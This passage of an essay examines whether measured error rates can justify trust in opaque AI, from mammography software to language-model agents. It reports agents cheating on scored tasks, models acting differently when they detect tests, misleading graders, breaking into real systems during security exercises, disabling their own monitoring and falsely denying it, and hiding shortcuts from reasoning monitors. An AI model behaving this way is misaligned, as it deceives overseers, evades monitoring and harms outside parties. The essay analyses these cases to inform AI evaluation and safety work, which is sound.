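Opacity affects whether the FDA reviews a program. US law exempts some software that advises doctors, but only if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice. The limits of this exemption have been hard to enforce, and Epic's sepsis model came into use in hospitals without an FDA review.

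Developers can improve an AI program every few months, but each new version may make different mistakes. A maker normally needs a new FDA review for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since a 2022 change in the law, it can instead ask the agency to approve a plan for future changes in advance. Under guidance completed in December 2024, the plan should describe the changes, explain how the maker will retrain and test the program, and assess the risks. Once the plan is approved, the maker can release updates that follow it. In January 2025 the FDA also recommended, in draft guidance, that makers report performance for different groups of patients and monitor programs after sale.

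*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* shows how much an update can change. It compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 of what appears to be the program used in MASAI, on mammograms from Norway. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. Both gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. The newer version looks better, but MASAI tested version 1.7 and used the top score to decide which mammograms a second radiologist would read.

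Even a program that stays the same can need adjusting at a new clinic. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated a Google program on 115,973 stored mammograms from five British screening services. The program detected 54.1% of the cancers found over 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist, but gave slightly more false alarms. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care. They had to reset its cut-off because the new cases differed too much from the stored ones.

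## Whether the argument carries over to general-purpose AI

A program that reads mammograms does one job, but a large language model, the main kind of general-purpose AI, can write a letter, a computer program or a diagnosis. The model is a neural network that developers train on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text a user supplies. If researchers pick one job in advance, they can measure how often the model gets it wrong, much as they would for a blood test.

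### A language model as diagnostician

Microsoft's researchers tested the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) in a study that *Science* published in October 2026. The system uses several AI agents, programs that act step by step under the control of a language model, as a panel of doctors who question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results. On 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis 83% of the time. Physicians reached it 36% of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

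With 304 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 83% runs from about 79% to 87%, so chance cannot explain the gap. The choice of physicians may explain some of it. *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, points out that specialists or whole teams normally handle such cases, while the study included only generalists working alone. Journals also choose cases because they are unusual, so the 83% is weak evidence of how the system would do with ordinary patients. Nobody in the study was treating real people, so it could not show whether patients would do better with the system. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will use the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians.

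Early studies of medical tests often have the same gaps, and the Boston study is the usual next step. Much of the system's ability came from underlying language models designed for more than diagnosis. So Premise 3, that investigators can measure the error rate of opaque AI in the same way, holds for a general-purpose model once somebody has specified the task, the patients and the right answers.

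### Answers that people can check

An error rate matters less when users can check each answer. In October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how long computers need to solve a certain logic puzzle. The proof came with code in Lean, a language whose small checking program confirms that every step follows from earlier ones. Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

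A mathematician who distrusts the model can accept the theorem, because a proof's validity does not depend on how anyone found it. She still has to trust the checking program, which experts can inspect, and make sure the statement in the code is the one she cares about.

Earlier that month OpenAI had posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, which a computer can check. Lean rejects a proof with a false step, so either the three had no complete Lean proof or their code proved something other than what the manuscripts claimed. Readers have to look for mistakes themselves in the 400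 or so manuscripts without code, and the three withdrawals in a day give only a minimum for the number of manuscripts with mistakes.

Heidari and Mohseni argue that confirming an AI's accuracy requires a check that does not depend entirely on that AI. Lean provides such a check for mathematical proofs, but few other tasks have one as good. A manager who asks for a summary of a thousand documents would have to read them all to know what the summary left out. A patient may learn only months later whether a diagnosis was right. An agent that can send emails or run programs may do damage before anyone checks its actions.

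### Many uses, many error rates

Someone who cannot check a tool's answers needs to know how often they are wrong, and a general-purpose model's error rate depends on the question. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, measures how often models guess when they do not know a fact. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on 4%, according to the firm's October figures.

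Gray Swan, a security startup, measures how often agents cheat, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Across the 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, also reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat.

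So the model with the best record on cheating had a poor record on guessing. Someone who wants reliable facts needs a different figure from someone who wants an honest agent, and neither figure is the model's overall error rate. The guessing rate also has to be read alongside the share of answers the model knows. A model that knows 90% of the answers and guesses on 59% of the rest is wrong about 6% of the time, while one that knows 40% and guesses at the same rate is wrong about 35% of the time.

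Rates of cheating also vary from test to test. Gray Swan measured a rate of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher writing as peralice (2026) reports an average of about 10% on a different set of scenarios. The model hardly ever cheated in most of them, but the rate was 34% in one scenario from earlier work.

One reply, suggested by London's conditions for medical AI, is to validate each use as a separate tool. Microsoft has begun to do this with MAI-DxO. But a doctor who has a validated assistant open for writing discharge letters can ask it about a drug dose a minute later, and nobody may have measured how well it answers such questions. A model's record across many tasks is some evidence of how it will do on a new one, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Still, a buyer who had inferred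 GPT-6.2 Astra's guessing rate from its cheating rate would have been badly wrong.

### Updates, copies and users

Even if a hospital measures the error rate for its own use, the figure applies only to the version of the model it tested. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses what happens when experts cannot say why a new version gives a different output from the old one for the same input. Users learn from experience when to trust a tool, and after an update that experience may mislead them. Sometimes nobody has recorded what changed, and sometimes the information is in a technical document that a clinician has no time to read during an emergency.

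Ferrario and Hatherley think developers should keep updating their models, because a fixed model gradually stops fitting a changing world. Since announcing every change would overwhelm users with detail, they propose that developers set thresholds in advance and tell each group of users about changes large enough to affect how far they should rely on the system. The European Union's AI Act requires a new assessment of high-risk systems after a "substantial modification", but many smaller changes also matter to users. The proposal is sensible for a program with a few known uses but harder to apply to a language model, because developers can compare versions only on tasks that somebody tests, and people use language models for thousands of others.

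Copies of a model all have the same weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time. The majority of three copies would be wrong only 2.8% of the time if their errors were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed on the same questions. In the second case, their agreement would be no better evidence than the agreement among Jennifer Rufer's repeated blood tests. In practice, copies rarely produce identical text, because developers build some randomness into the choice of words, so taking a vote can remove occasional slips but not a mistake that the model has learned. If every agent on MAI-DxO's panel runs on the same model, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among several doctors.

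Agents can also pick up errors from one another. *Google descubre que su IA hace trampa al intentar resolver problemas matemáticos* (Miranda, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents working on mathematical problems learned to cheat from each other. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on a message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Counting these as 700 independent failures would misjudge the risk, as would counting 700 well-behaved agents as independent successes. Pregnancy strips from a bad batch also fail together, but a pharmacy can switch to another batch. Everyone who uses the same version of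 a model is exposed to the same faults, although one repair can also fix them for everyone.

What users type affects the error rate. Google DeepMind researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro computer tasks with plausible but wrong advice on how to do them. Its success rate fell from 67.4% to 36.0%, according to EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026). Warning the model to watch for bad suggestions recovered only part of the loss. A person who misunderstands a problem may therefore get worse answers than the published rate suggests, and is also less likely to notice.

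An error rate measured on ordinary requests cannot show how often an attacker will succeed, because attackers choose their requests deliberately and keep searching until one works. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that the safeguards on every system it had tested could still be bypassed. A government summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, adds that the time its testers needed to find a general method of doing so rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold improvement. Drug testing in sport has a similar problem, since athletes can swap samples. Officials therefore watch the athlete produce the sample, a check that better laboratory work could not replace.

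### Models that recognise a test

A pregnancy strip reacts to hCG in the same way whether a patient or an investigator is using it, but some machines behave differently when they are being tested. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run their full pollution controls only during them. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had noticed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary drives, since repeating the official laboratory test would not have revealed it.

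A language model can do this without being programmed to. Its training text may include descriptions of AI tests, and a test often contains clues that it is a test. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) gives inconsistent data and unrealistic responses from software tools as examples. Researchers call a model's judgment that it is being tested "evaluation awareness", whether or not the judgment is correct.

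In December 2026 AISI published findings from its pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that in 96% of episodes the model considered whether it was being evaluated. This figure resembles a sensitivity without a specificity, because every episode was a test and the figure does not show how often the same thought occurs in ordinary work. If it occurs there as often, it does not distinguish tests from real use, and the test results may carry over quite well. The model may also have considered the possibility without believing it, and AISI's figure does not show that it behaved any differently as a result.

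In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains how Anthropic looked for an effect of test awareness on the model's choices. An investigator reviewed transcripts of an automated audit using interpretability tools, which look for meaningful patterns in a network's internal activity. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the tools had connected test awareness with a concrete choice by the model. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

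cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how the model would have behaved without this awareness. The 43% does not show whether the affected choices were better or worse, or by how much. People who want to rely on a test result need the model to behave the same way whether or not it treats the situation as a test. A model with that property could recognise every test and its measured error rate would still be accurate.

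peralice measured the difference directly in one scenario that gave an agent an obvious opportunity to cheat. Some runs had an extra line at the start of the instructions: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

| Share of runs with cheating | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line made little difference to the older model, but it cut the newer model's cheating from a third of runs to 7%. An investigator who had run only the version with the line would have missed the higher rate. peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, and telling a model about a test is different from leaving it to notice one.

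The same work shows how a model can mislead the people who grade it. At first peralice thought the grading program had wrongly marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, because the model's descriptions of its solutions looked honest. Closer inspection showed that the numbers in the descriptions differed from those in the code.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a security exercise in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and in nine of 43 runs it acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then studied the model in simulated versions of the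 exercise. It frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to count such attacks as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning treats everything as a simulation. They are right, because a tool that mistakes real life for a test can do real harm. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The models may have been better trained, or they may have been better at recognising the test. Only better training would give much reason to expect the improvement in real use.

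Fingerprint examiners also know when researchers are testing them, and their measured error rates are still useful. Developers can disguise tests more easily than forensic scientists can, by building them from real tasks, and they can examine what agents do in real use. They can also interfere with a model's awareness that it is being tested. In 2025 Anthropic took an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and weakened internal signals linked to recognising tests, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Developers can use such experiments to estimate how much an ordinary test overstates how well a model behaves.

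None of these methods works well for the most serious errors, because investigators can't give an agent a real opportunity to attack a hospital as a test. Premise 3 is weakest for these errors. Investigators can measure how often an agent errs in simulations, but they need further evidence that the same rate applies outside them.

### Training against a warning sign

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, gives a reason to expect that training can make cheating harder to see. Developers train agents partly by giving points for completing a task and taking points away when a monitor detects a broken rule. If breaking a rule earns 10 extra points and detection loses 50, an agent scores higher on average by breaking the rule whenever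 the chance of detection is below 20%. Training strengthens whatever earns the most points, so it can favour violations that the monitor misses, and more training can make them harder to detect. Baum shows what the incentives favour, but not how often models end up behaving this way.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty meant for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Open discussion of shortcuts dropped by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A test manufacturer could cause a similar problem by printing a control line on every strip, because users would no longer see when a test had failed.

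The accident shows that a warning sign can lose much of its value once developers train against it. It does not show that the model was trying to hide anything, because penalising certain sentences makes them rarer whatever caused them. Google says it avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. That protects the warning sign, but some shortcuts will probably still be missed, since about one in nine went unmentioned even before the penalty.

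### Who understands the model

Under the amended premise 2, users need both a measured error rate and people who can notice failures, explain them and warn others. Makers of pregnancy tests can explain the hook effect, but developers of language models often cannot explain a failure, and some say so. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that when a model summarises a document, nobody knows precisely why it chooses certain words or sometimes makes a mistake. In October 2026 OpenAI described agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that the company had no satisfying explanation.

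Researchers can explain some of what happens inside these models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how a small Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one, which did not match the mechanism the researchers had traced. Their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tested. By late 2026, Anthropic could use interpretability tools on its strongest models to connect an internal state, such as awareness of being tested, with a particular choice.

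This partial knowledge is useful, like knowing that the kidneys remove lithium from the body, but it mostly concerns single episodes that have already happened. A biochemist who knows how a pregnancy strip works can predict which patients will get a wrong result, and interpretability researchers are far from being able to make such predictions for a language model. In AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that developers cannot yet guarantee that their agents will always behave as intended.

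They also found that many of the properties that let people monitor agents are weakening, some faster than expected. One of AISI's measures is how hard a mathematical problem a model can solve without writing out any steps. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could solve only those that would take six. People can learn less from a model's written reasoning when it can work out more without writing anything down.

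### Counting rare and grave errors

By the rule of three, it takes about three million independent trials without an error to show that a tool goes wrong less than once in a million uses. Even that error rate may be too high for an agent that can delete records or break into a network. If people gave such agents 100 million tasks a day, one grave error per million tasks would mean 100 grave errors a day.

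AI developers can repeat trials far more cheaply than test-strip manufacturers can. After finding that Claude models had broken into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four incidents in all. The apparent incident rate depends on which transcripts one counts. The table's last row adds the AISI exercise with Mythos 5.

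| Cases counted | Incidents | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts searched (481 million) | 4 | 1 in 120 million |
| Transcripts that the first scan flagged for signs of internet access (9.2 million) | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| Security tests in Anthropic's original search for possible internet access (141,000) | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| AISI's runs of Mythos 5 with internet access (43) | 9 | 1 in 5 |

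The rows are not strictly comparable, because they cover different models and the last counts every run with harmful unsanctioned actions. The first row is reassuring mainly because it includes hundreds of millions of transcripts with no sign that the model could have reached an outside system. The last row is more relevant to someone who plans to give an agent a hard security task and an internet connection, even though it is small.

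The trials are not independent either. The same outside partner built all the tests behind Anthropic's four incidents, and a misconfiguration connected them to the internet.

Counting errors among millions of trials also requires a detector, which makes errors too. AISI uses a monitor to count attempts at cheating, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the totals as minimum estimates because the monitor may miss some. If a detector misses half of all grave errors, three million trials with none detected support an upper limit of two grave errors per million trials rather than one. Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The scan found all four known incidents again, which is a useful check, but a detector that misses half of such cases would still find all four about 6% of the time.

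### Substitutes for a single error rate

Rabanser and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose replacing an agent's single success rate with twelve measures of how consistent its results are when it repeats a task, how well it copes with changed conditions, how predictable its failures are and how much harm they do. An agent that always succeeds at the same 80% of tasks is easier to use safely than one that fails at random a fifth of the time, because people can learn which tasks not to give it. In the models they tested, reliability had improved much less than ability. Users can learn more from these measures than from one percentage, but a model that recognises tests could distort all twelve.

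Another substitute is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways, and OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has introduced them for its models. A company might argue that an AI office assistant cannot lose customers' money because it cannot make a payment without a person's approval. This argument does not require knowing how the model works or how often it makes mistakes, but it fails if there is a way round the approval. In Anthropic's four incidents, the barrier that was supposed to keep the models off the internet did not exist. A safety case should therefore list its assumptions so that others can check them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on the key assumptions behind its assessment of the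 risk of losing control of the model.

Incident reports can show which assumptions were false. AISI published one in August 2026 about the exercise with Mythos 5 and paused its riskiest security tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute resumed most of its testing about two months later, after tightening controls on internet access and arranging to monitor tests as they run. But people can report only the incidents they notice, and Anthropic did not find one of its four, which happened in January 2026, until August.

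Limits on use reduce the harm from errors but not their frequency. In the treatment threshold, they lower H, the harm of acting on a wrong result, so a less reliable tool can still be worth using. An office worker who reads every letter an AI drafts before sending it risks little, even if one draft in ten contains a mistake. The same error rate would be intolerable in an agent that orders drugs for patients by itself. Requiring a person to approve each order would help, but it would slow the work down, and a doctor who has approved 99 correct orders may not read the hundredth carefully.
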